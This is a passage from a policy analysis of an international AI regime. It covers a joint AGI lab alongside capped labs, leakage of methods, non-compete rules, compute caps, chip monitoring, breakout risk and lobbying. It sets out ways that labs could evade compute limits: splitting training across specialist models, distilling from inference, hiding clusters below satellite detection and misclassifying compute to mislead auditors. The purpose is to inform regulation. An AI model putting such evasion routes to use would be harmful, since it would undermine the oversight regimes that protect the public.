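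In MacAskill's design, staff could move between the tiers without changing employers. The project contracts the development of AGI to one or more existing companies, and he names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. He hopes that much larger training runs will make the work attractive to them. His draft treaty bans only training above the threshold, so a contractor could work in both tiers, developing the joint lab's models while still selling its own smaller ones.

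In the starting case, if secret methods raised the joint lab's lead to 300-fold and its contractor's commercial division used them too, the lab would be only 100-fold ahead of that division. If the methods then improved sixfold a year, the division would match the joint lab's day-one model in 2.6 years. A separate capped lab that also started 100-fold behind, but whose methods improved threefold a year, would take 4.2 years.

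MacAskill's treaty gives the project ownership of all the intellectual property its work produces, and passing any of it to a private company requires the same double two-thirds approval as releasing a model. This would stop a contractor from openly selling the project's code. It would be much less effective against an engineer who works on the project and also advises the commercial team, or a manager who decides the budgets of both.

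The project could require a contractor to keep the two teams apart. The strictest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas. The contractor would also have to separate its software, because an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal restricted methods to staff who aren't allowed to see them. More simply, the project could hire the staff itself or require the contractor to give up its commercial AI business while under contract. But the companies best able to build AGI also have the most valuable businesses to give up.

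### How much would leak

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project compared four levels of openness for frontier research. It was considering several American and Chinese companies under joint regulation rather than one exclusive lab, and its main concern was leaks to secret projects, but the four options can also apply to a joint lab.

Under what the group calls total research transparency, the public can see nearly all algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and some sensitive settings stay in a database that no person can read directly. To further protect the weights, only about one megabyte of data per second may leave the research data centres. At that rate, a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly twelve days to get out. The limit does not protect methods, because a hundred megabytes of code would take less than two minutes.

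Filtered transparency puts the researchers and their computers inside a secure perimeter, with American and Chinese auditors. Reports can leave if both sides approve, and weights can go to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers can come and go, and the AI Futures Project expects them to be the main source of leaks. Under algorithmic security, staff and auditors live on site and cannot leave or send information out. The remaining option is to ban compute-heavy AI research, so that there is nothing new to leak and no place for a joint lab.

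The group guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It reached these figures by judgement and calls them very rough. They depend on how much progress comes from ideas such as better architectures, which spread easily, and how much from large datasets, which don't. The group's members say they are not security experts and would like experts to make more detailed forecasts, including of how quickly leaks would happen.

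In the starting case, suppose the joint lab's algorithms improve sixfold a year, the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If a share s of each year's gain leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale, the capped labs' efficiency rises by a factor of 6^s from leaks alone. The time they need to reach the joint lab's day-one level is:

catch-up time = ln(100) ÷ (s × ln(6))

This gives 3.8 years at 67 per cent, 5.5 years at 47 per cent and 18 years at 14 per cent. The calculation assumes that the capped labs do no research of their own, that they learn of each discovery as soon as the joint lab makes it, and that each discovery helps them as much at 10^25 FLOP as it does the joint lab at 10^27. It also assumes that the joint lab keeps doing research, because a lab that stops has nothing new to leak.

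Capped labs would also do their own research. Suppose that without any leaks their efficiency would triple every year. The effect of leaks depends on how much they overlap with what the capped labs discover themselves. The two gains multiply if there is no overlap, while with complete overlap the capped labs progress at the faster of the two rates. The table gives the catch-up time in years.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Leaks alone | Own research, no overlap | Own research, complete overlap |
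|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 18 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| No leaks | 0% | never | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Locking the staff in raises the catch-up time from 5.5 years to 18 if capped labs rely entirely on leaks. Once they do their own research, it gains the joint lab at most one year, and perhaps nothing. The true figure is probably between the last two columns, because labs working on similar problems often find similar solutions, but not always the same ones.

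Leaks threaten an absolute ceiling more than a relative gap. Even at a leak rate of 67 per cent, leaks alone improve the capped labs' methods only 3.3-fold a year. A joint lab that improves sixfold a year would still increase its lead, but the capped labs would keep moving towards whatever level is dangerous.

### What courts can stop

A recent dispute between two American companies illustrates how hard it is to prove that an idea has moved with an employee. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Li, in August 2025. A month later it sued his prospective employer, OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI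 Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal secrets, or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026).

Judge Lin let xAI amend its case, then dismissed it for good in June. In the amended case, xAI argued that OpenAI had wanted information about advanced training techniques and how xAI developed its Grok models. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work and that this does not imply wrongdoing (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI said that Li had never worked for it and that it neither wanted nor had any of xAI's secrets.

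The case never went to trial, so it doesn't establish what the eight people knew or whether any of it was useful to OpenAI. It does show how much a capped lab could ask in a job interview without breaking the law, and that several people can move together. That matters if the joint lab protects its secrets by splitting them among its staff.

The law is more useful against people who take files, because uploading leaves a record that investigators can find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 American indictment of a Chinese national who worked for a large technology company, uploaded its proprietary technical information and left to start a company. Former employees who only remember information leave no such record, and may not even realise that something they know is a secret.

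A non-compete clause bars people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. A breach is easy to prove, because a court only needs to know where the person works. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such clauses, so a joint lab would need a treaty that overrode local law in every member state. Members would also have to enforce the clause against their own national labs, even when they wanted their experts back.

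### Cooling-off periods and closed sites

A cooling-off period, during which a departing employee stays away from other AI work, is only useful if it lasts until the capped labs have found the secrets for themselves. The better the joint lab keeps its secrets, the longer that takes. Suppose both start with equally efficient methods, which then improve sixfold a year at the joint lab and threefold at the capped labs, with no leaks. An employee who leaves after one year knows methods twice as efficient as the capped labs', and the capped labs need about eight months to catch up with what that employee knows. After three years the joint lab's methods are eight times as efficient, and catching up takes 23 months. After five years it takes more than three years.

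The field moves fast, so a researcher who returns after a three-year ban may find that much of their skill is out of date. Since only the joint lab trains the largest models, a specialist who leaves it may have nowhere else to use that skill anyway. The lab could pay people their full salary during the ban, which would cost little compared with a training run. But money would not fully make up for a lost career, and some of the best researchers would turn the job down.

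Compartmentalizing knowledge is a milder protection. If each person knows only part of a training recipe, a capped lab has to hire several people to reconstruct it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the main principle for protecting methods, and they expect little burden from a simple rule that only teams who need a piece of research should see it. The strictest compartmentalization is a real obstacle to research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

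That level is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. It would require security-cleared staff, no remote work on protected methods, travel limits, and possibly on-site housing. The next level down already includes reviewing employees' social media posts, making them report relationships, and searching them as they leave. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on the costs of such measures and the need for them, but disagreed on whether they were worth it for a given organisation.

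MacAskill thinks an international project could recruit the best people and persuade them to accept "arduous" security more easily than a purely American one. That may be true for some, but few people would live in a compound for years, and foreign staff would be far from their families. Isolation isn't completely reliable either. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, a closed wartime site. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 14 per cent is for a site that nobody may leave.

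A secrecy contract that prevents a researcher from helping a capped lab might also prevent them from warning the public or a parliament that the joint lab is ignoring a danger. Whistleblower protection is part of the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels, but a whistleblower on a sealed site would have to rely on the auditors inside it. Outsiders wouldn't have enough information to know whether those auditors were doing their job.

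### The case for letting methods out

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency even though it expects most algorithms to leak. Its members are more worried about bad regulation than about secret projects that use leaked methods. When only the companies understand the latest systems, governments depend on advice from the people they regulate. If the research is public, academics and competitors can check claims about safety, and courts can examine whether a regulator is acting fairly. Public research also makes it much harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model.

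A 2026 post by a METR staff member on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports this argument from experience. METR had recently assessed the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models. It had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact the answers, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything that went into the report. In one exercise, a single employee spent three weeks hiding from their manager what they had learned. The author argues that open research would let a much larger group spot unexpected problems and see whether companies were following the rules.

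The post also admits that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of America's lead over China. The author expects to end up with something more limited that relies on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the American government to oppose the idea. It also concedes that if companies had to publish their results, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

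The AI Futures Project's argument for openness only partly applies to an exclusive international lab. The project wants several companies in several countries to stay roughly level, so it sees helping the others catch up as a benefit of openness. For an exclusive lab, this is the main drawback. But an exclusive lab also needs outside scrutiny more, because it has no competitor at the same level whose staff could recognise a mistake.

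The project guesses that moving from filtered to total transparency, which would open the joint lab to more scrutiny, would shorten the capped labs' catch-up time by only about four months. The figure is about the same in both columns that include the capped labs' own research. A joint lab that intends to let its staff return home is already accepting most of the leaks, so publishing its methods as well would reduce its lead only a little more.

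Openness shortens the joint lab's lead more if AI systems take over its research. If the joint lab's algorithms improved sixtyfold a year while the capped labs' own research still delivered threefold, the capped labs would reach the joint lab's day-one level in 1.2 to 1.7 years under total transparency, or 2.8 to 4.2 years if the site were sealed. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by having governments limit how fast algorithms improve, which leaves fewer new secrets to leak. A joint lab could publish its methods under the same limit, but if it ran automated research at full speed, it would have a strong reason to seal the site just when outsiders most needed to see inside.

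## What a hard compute limit has to cover

Better methods, copied answers and former joint-lab staff all help a capped lab get more out of 10^25 FLOP. A cap on training-run size doesn't prevent any of this. Governments that want to keep capped labs behind the joint lab can also limit other uses of compute, or lower the cap every year to cancel the gains. Either way, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what their owners do with them.

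### The limits in the proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI. Four of them give figures: the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which designs a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and others; and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table gives training runs in FLOP and cluster speeds in FLOP per second. A cluster is a group of chips that work together, and the H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

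| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Post-training | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Ban above 10^23 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 | 10^17 |
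| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | None | 10^20 | 10^18 |

A limit on training runs restricts the compute that goes into one model, while a limit on cluster speed restricts how quickly anyone could finish a run, including an illegal one. A cluster at the 10^19 FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path* would need 3.2 years at full speed to match the joint lab's 10^27 FLOP, but one at Aguirre's limit would need less than four months. Developers may exceed the lower figures with a licence or under inspection, so a regulator learns of a large project before it gets near the ban.

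The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. If efficiency triples every year, a lab capped at 10^24 FLOP needs 6.3 years to do what a lab capped at 10^27 can do immediately. The figures differ partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low figure to be safe, just under the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. Miotti raised the proposed cap from 10^24 for MAGIC in 2023 to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*.

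The 10^25 in the table is weaker support for the starting case than it seems. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and a developer that crosses it comes under closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses it similarly, putting general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a special category of "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on runs above 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find that treaty proposals generally start regulating at lower levels, from 10^21 in Miotti's draft treaty to 10^25 in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI.

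Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of the schemes they review, also limits the joint lab. It reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans everyone, including that laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25. The joint lab's lead in training compute could therefore never exceed 250-fold, and capped labs would take five years to catch up if efficiency triples every year. The upper limit partly addresses the objection that a dangerous run is dangerous whoever carries it out, but it also prevents the joint lab from widening its lead once it reaches the ceiling.

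### What a limit on training leaves out

A lab can go on training a model it has already finished. When the cap takes effect, some labs will own models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and anyone will be able to download some of those. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft treaty therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. They accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but a large change to those weights takes enough chips for inspectors to notice.

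The same ratio would give a post-training limit of 10^24 FLOP in the starting case. Regulators would also have to add up all the training in a model's history. If the limit applied to each run separately, a lab could do ten runs in a row, each starting from the previous result, and legally put 10^25 FLOP into a model that was already above the cap.

Reinforcement learning makes the counting harder, because the model uses compute to write its practice attempts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify this writing as inference. A regulator who uses a similar definition but counts only training could miss much of the compute that improved the model. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about what should count towards a threshold. Some would count only pre-training, and others would include post-training and even the compute used to run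 the model afterwards.

Running a model for longer can make up for weaker training. Suppose a capped lab's model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1 per cent of its attempts, and a program can check whether each attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after a hundred attempts and 99 per cent after five hundred. The lab can therefore make a weak model dangerous without training it further. This works best when attempts are easy to check, so it helps a hacker more than someone trying to design a pathogen, who can't test each attempt on a computer.

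A training cap also leaves a lab free to run large numbers of automated researchers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and its model uses 10^11 parameters. At a tenth of the chips' full speed, the lab could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by stopping before anyone has trained a model that can do substantial AI research. A regime with a joint lab can't rely on that, because the joint lab may well build such a model itself.

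A lab can also divide its training compute between several models. It could train ten specialists with 10^25 FLOP each, one for chemistry, one for programming and so on, and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. Training them would take 10^26 FLOP in total, although no single run would break the cap. The combined system would probably be worse than a single model trained with 10^26 FLOP at problems that cross several fields, but it could still be far better overall than any one of the specialists.

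Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term compute structuring for splitting or altering workloads to avoid regulation. They derive a way to detect it from what cloud providers could realistically observe. Detection is useful against a lab that disguises one large run as many small ones. But the lab with ten specialists isn't disguising anything, so the law would have to count models that work together as a single model.

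A capped lab could also use inference to get around a limit on training compute. It could spend 10^26 FLOP having its model reason at length about difficult problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them with 10^25 FLOP. The new model would learn to quickly produce answers that its predecessor could only work out slowly, and the lab could repeat the process. To close this gap, regulators would have to count the compute that produced the training data, as they might with answers copied from the joint lab. They would then need inference records for every dataset.

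A limit on all the compute a lab uses would cover every one of these gaps. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP a year, the lab could run about 3,200 chips continuously, each at 10^15 FLOP per second. It could put a tenth of its allowance into one run at the cap and use the rest for experiments. But with the model and efficiency from the example above, those chips could serve only about 32,000 customers at a time, with nothing left for research. Most AI companies could not survive at that scale. Regulators would have to exempt the compute that serves customers, and inspectors would have to tell it apart from the rest.

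### A cap that falls every year

Closing these gaps does not stop ordinary algorithmic progress. To cancel it, the cap has to fall by a factor of g every year:

cap after t years = 10^25 ÷ g^t

The table shows how many years pass before the cap reaches each level. The last column gives the time 16 H100s need for a run of that size. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 10^22 and 10^24, assuming that the chips run at half speed with low-precision arithmetic, and the other values are scaled from theirs.

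| Cap | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 years |
| 10^24 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2 years |
| 10^23 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 73 days |
| 10^22 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7 days |
| 10^21 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 18 hours |

After eight years at g = 3, the cap would be lower than the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A powerful home computer that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second could reach 10^21 FLOP in less than four months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

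Long before that, the cap would affect many people who have no interest in building frontier AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If chips keep giving 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the same computing speed will cost about $60,000 after 6.3 years. At that price, university departments, hospitals and small companies could exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP within a week or so. Many of them would be training models for narrow purposes, but a regulator couldn't tell from a FLOP count whether a model only reads X-rays or is a general one. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that officials consider safe. A regulator would have to judge more exemptions as the cap falls.

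Lowering the cap does not affect existing models. A lab that legally trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in the first year still has it in the seventh, when the cap is about a thousand times lower. Better methods also make each FLOP of post-training more useful, so the limit on post-training has to fall as fast as the cap. If it stays at a tenth of the cap, it reaches 10^21 FLOP after 6.3 years, and someone with 16 H100s could exceed it in a day.

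Inspectors would also have a harder time spotting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the first two to stay manageable as thresholds fall. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building if they have doubts, and new chips come from very few factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need.

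Hidden chips are much harder to find when fewer are needed for a violation. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity records also help less at that scale, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power.

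Researchers can find some chips by following the money. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Their 10,000-chip threshold for reliable detection rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it also assumes that the owner isn't hiding the facility. If the owner is, they say, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

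A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, so the cap in the starting case is already at the edge of what satellite monitoring can enforce. The same cluster would need 3.2 years to match the joint lab's first model. After 4.2 years of threefold annual efficiency gains, matching that model would take only 10^25 FLOP, or about twelve days on the hidden cluster and about four months on 1,000 chips.

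Regulators can therefore keep lowering the cap for longer than they can enforce it. With each cut, a hidden lab would gain on the honest labs that comply. If the joint lab's lead is meant to protect against secret projects as well as declared labs, a falling cap probably becomes unreliable within a few years, unless detection improves or algorithmic progress slows.

### Limits on use and limits on possession

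Most of these rules let a lab or country own as many chips as it can buy, as long as nobody uses them to train above the cap. Owners can then run medical software, translation and other AI services on them. But a country could also use the same chips for a breakout, in which it leaves the treaty, openly or in secret, and tries to build frontier AI before others can stop it.

The more chips a country has, the less time the others have to respond. At full speed and 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 100,000 chips would match the joint lab's 10^27 FLOP in just under four months, and a million would do so in twelve days. A country that has kept to the cap for years could therefore close much of the joint lab's lead in weeks, if its chips are already wired together and its engineers know how to run that many at once. In Gan's model, a growing chip stock also shortens the time the follower needs to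 catch up.

Limits on possessing chips give the other countries more time to respond to a breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments destroyed existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to let people keep their chips, because existing models are useful, and they rely on inspectors to notice a breakout. Their draft allows limits on annual chip production, so that owners can replace ageing chips but not build up stocks.

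Some technical measures lie between the two kinds of limit. Training currently needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that allow a cluster to run models but not to train large ones. A country that breaks out would have to rewire its data centres first. Al Ramiah and colleagues list chips that stop working without a renewed licence and chips that can only connect in fixed groups, but say that not all of these mechanisms are ready to use. Researchers are working on training methods that need less traffic between chips, which would weaken the cable rule.

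Tom Davidson criticises large chip stocks in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is the agreement in *AI 2040* under which America and China hold back software progress from about 2030 while building more computing power. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

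The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal fails in 2033, after two tenfold increases in compute, the explosion would be 25 times faster than in 2030. By 2040 it would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then researchers would also have published algorithms that the agreement prohibits companies from using, and a defector could use them all at once. Davidson adds that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would be tempted to go first if it suspected the others might.

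A reader of the post's LessWrong copy doubts the 600-fold figure because some research takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, more chips don't shorten the week. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day, but the main point holds, since a defector with far more chips would still move faster.

Plan A is designed so that a country that breaks the deal loses its chips. America's data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the defector's data centres.

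Davidson sees three weaknesses. Detection might take days, giving the defector time to copy its model weights and methods to a safe place. The defector might also defend its data centres or disable the shutdown mechanism in advance. He worries most that the victim would decide not to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. If America cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own, while America would already be ahead. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or America could rebuild quickly. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems might one day carry out the destruction without human approval, which would mean handing them a very large decision.

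He leans towards the opposite order, with a ban on new chips and data centres and slow progress through software, because it is easier to build chips later than to persuade owners to destroy them. He isn't sure that this is safer, because progress through larger models may be easier to supervise, and better software leaks to secret projects.

Leaks are the larger problem for the two-tier arrangement, since capped labs can use better software but not larger runs. Davidson proposes favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing the software so closely around the joint lab's own chips that it runs badly on others. Governments could also hold most of the world's chips at the joint lab, leaving few for the capped labs. That would lengthen breakout time for every country except the joint lab's host, which could seize the chips and the best models in a day.

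### Limiting the share of compute that goes into research

A government can also leave the chips with the companies and restrict how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen published a plan for this in November 2026. Without restrictions, their example company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities work, including 2 per cent that serves customers but also produces training data. With "pacing", capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

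The company first logs every job its chips run, including details such as who started it and which model and data it used. It then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else, with help from AI systems and human reviewers. Capabilities work covers anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't classify as capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the result.

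Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too easy to cheat and discuss seven ways to do it. For example, a company could rent chips elsewhere that don't appear in its log, or label capabilities research as something harmless. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies try hard to mislead the auditor. This is their estimate for their own design, which no company has used. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports spending 20 per cent on capabilities could really be spending 26 per cent. For a lab with 100,000 chips, the hidden compute would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year, or nineteen training runs at the cap.

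In the starting case, limiting the compute that capped labs spend on capabilities would affect their research, which a training cap barely touches. The effect depends on how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. Suppose a capped lab's efficiency triples every year when it spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities. If the pace of progress, on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to the compute spent, cutting that share to 20 per cent raises the catch-up time from 4.2 years to about 14. If the pace is proportional to the square root of compute, the catch-up time rises to 7.6 years. If progress depends mainly on people and data, the catch-up time hardly changes.

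A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work also loosens as a company grows. A company that cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent will use as much compute on capabilities work as before once its total compute has grown 3.3-fold. If its chip stock triples every year, that takes thirteen months. To slow capped labs for longer, regulators would have to limit the amount of compute as well as the share.

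Other groups have proposed similar rules for the leading companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes requirements for how American companies allocate compute, and recommends moving to international rules as early as possible. It also considers rewarding companies for lowering their assessed risk, which it describes as the ideal regime if a government runs it well. But risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this regime. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would shift resources, for example towards inference and new applications, only after automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. In a two-tier regime, the same rules could apply to the joint lab when its members want it to slow down without stopping.

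### What inspectors can and cannot confirm

Inspectors can do most where there is something physical to check. They can count the chips in a declared building, track new chips from the factory and confirm that a machine is off. They can also verify a declared training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results, but they can't do this for undeclared runs.

For now, the more reliable methods need people on site. Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can securely report their own activity will take two to five years to develop. They think owners might add such features to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres, or the chips would have to be off.

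Establishing what computation is for is much harder than detecting it. A million copies of a model that answer customers' questions use the same kind of computation as a million copies that do AI research. An inspector can't tell them apart with power meters and network sensors, and has to read at least some of the text. Dean and Larsen's logs leave out the conversations of customers whose contracts prohibit the company from keeping them, so the company needs a separate method to classify that part of its compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check those for capabilities research. That is a sensible use of limited time, but under a falling cap the important jobs get smaller every year.

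National labs would be the hardest to inspect, because some work for armies or intelligence services. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that this different treatment might harm the treaty if members see it as unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also have a reason to call a site sensitive, since inspectors would then get less physical access.

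No inspection of compute can measure capability directly, so regulators would still have to test the finished models.

Detection also has to lead to action, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave outside their analysis. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every monitored cluster within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. A country with a million chips would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in twelve days, and the inspectors' journey could take up to half a day of that. Other governments would have the remaining days to agree that the evidence is good enough, choose a response and carry it out.

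## Lobbying for exemptions and revising the cap

Inspectors enforce the cap that member governments agree on, but those governments can raise it, postpone it or grant exemptions. Companies and ministries would keep asking them to, because a few organisations pay for the cap while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose the cap costs ten companies $100 billion a year in lost business and spares the world's eight billion people harm worth $1 trillion a year. The total benefit is ten times the cost, but each company loses $10 billion a year and can sensibly spend hundreds of millions trying to get it back. Each person gains $125 a year from disasters that never happen, and is unlikely even to write to a politician about it.

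A defence or science ministry doesn't need lobbyists, since it belongs to the government that casts the vote. It can also point to anything the joint lab's models do that its own models can't. The companies that MacAskill's project hires would defend the cap because they would profit from it, and so would some developers that can't afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, since they lose nothing under it. But this second group would shrink every year as chips got cheaper and the cap fell.

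### What AI companies spend on politics

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own headline figures add up to only $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia's spending has risen fastest, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to over $6 million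 in the first nine months of 2026.

These are small sums for such companies. At 2025 prices, $7.5 million buys 240 H100 chips, which would need sixteen months to train one model at the cap. A tenfold rise in the cap would give every capped lab the equivalent of 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. Even a slim chance of winning such an increase would justify far more lobbying than the companies do now.

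They and their investors spend more on elections. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The Intercept, reports that two networks of political committees spent $50.7 million in that year's primaries. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors back one network, Leading the Future. People connected with Anthropic back the other, Public First, which supports stricter rules. In one New York district, spending for and against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill, reached $21.3 million.

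None of this proves that the spending influences policy. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a disclosure doesn't show whether a company got its way, or even which side it took on a bill. Public First spent money in support of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a company can sincerely favour strict rules for the industry and still ask for an exemption of its own.

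Voters have also pushed back. The two networks' spending fell to about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election, and Arab48 links the fall to public anger about data centres and jobs. In one poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said support from AI political committees would make them less likely to back a candidate. So the many people who gain from a rule can sometimes defend it if they notice a threat to it. They would probably notice if governments raised the cap to 10^26, but would pay much less attention to a change in how inspectors count operations.

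### Delays, exemptions and new ways of counting

Governments can loosen a cap without raising the limit. They can postpone it, exempt a category of users, change what counts towards it, or stop punishing people who exceed it. Lawmakers have recently done several of these things to AI rules that were far less demanding than a cap would be.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, credit decisions and policing. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. They now have until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The amendment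 also eased the requirements for some categories of business.

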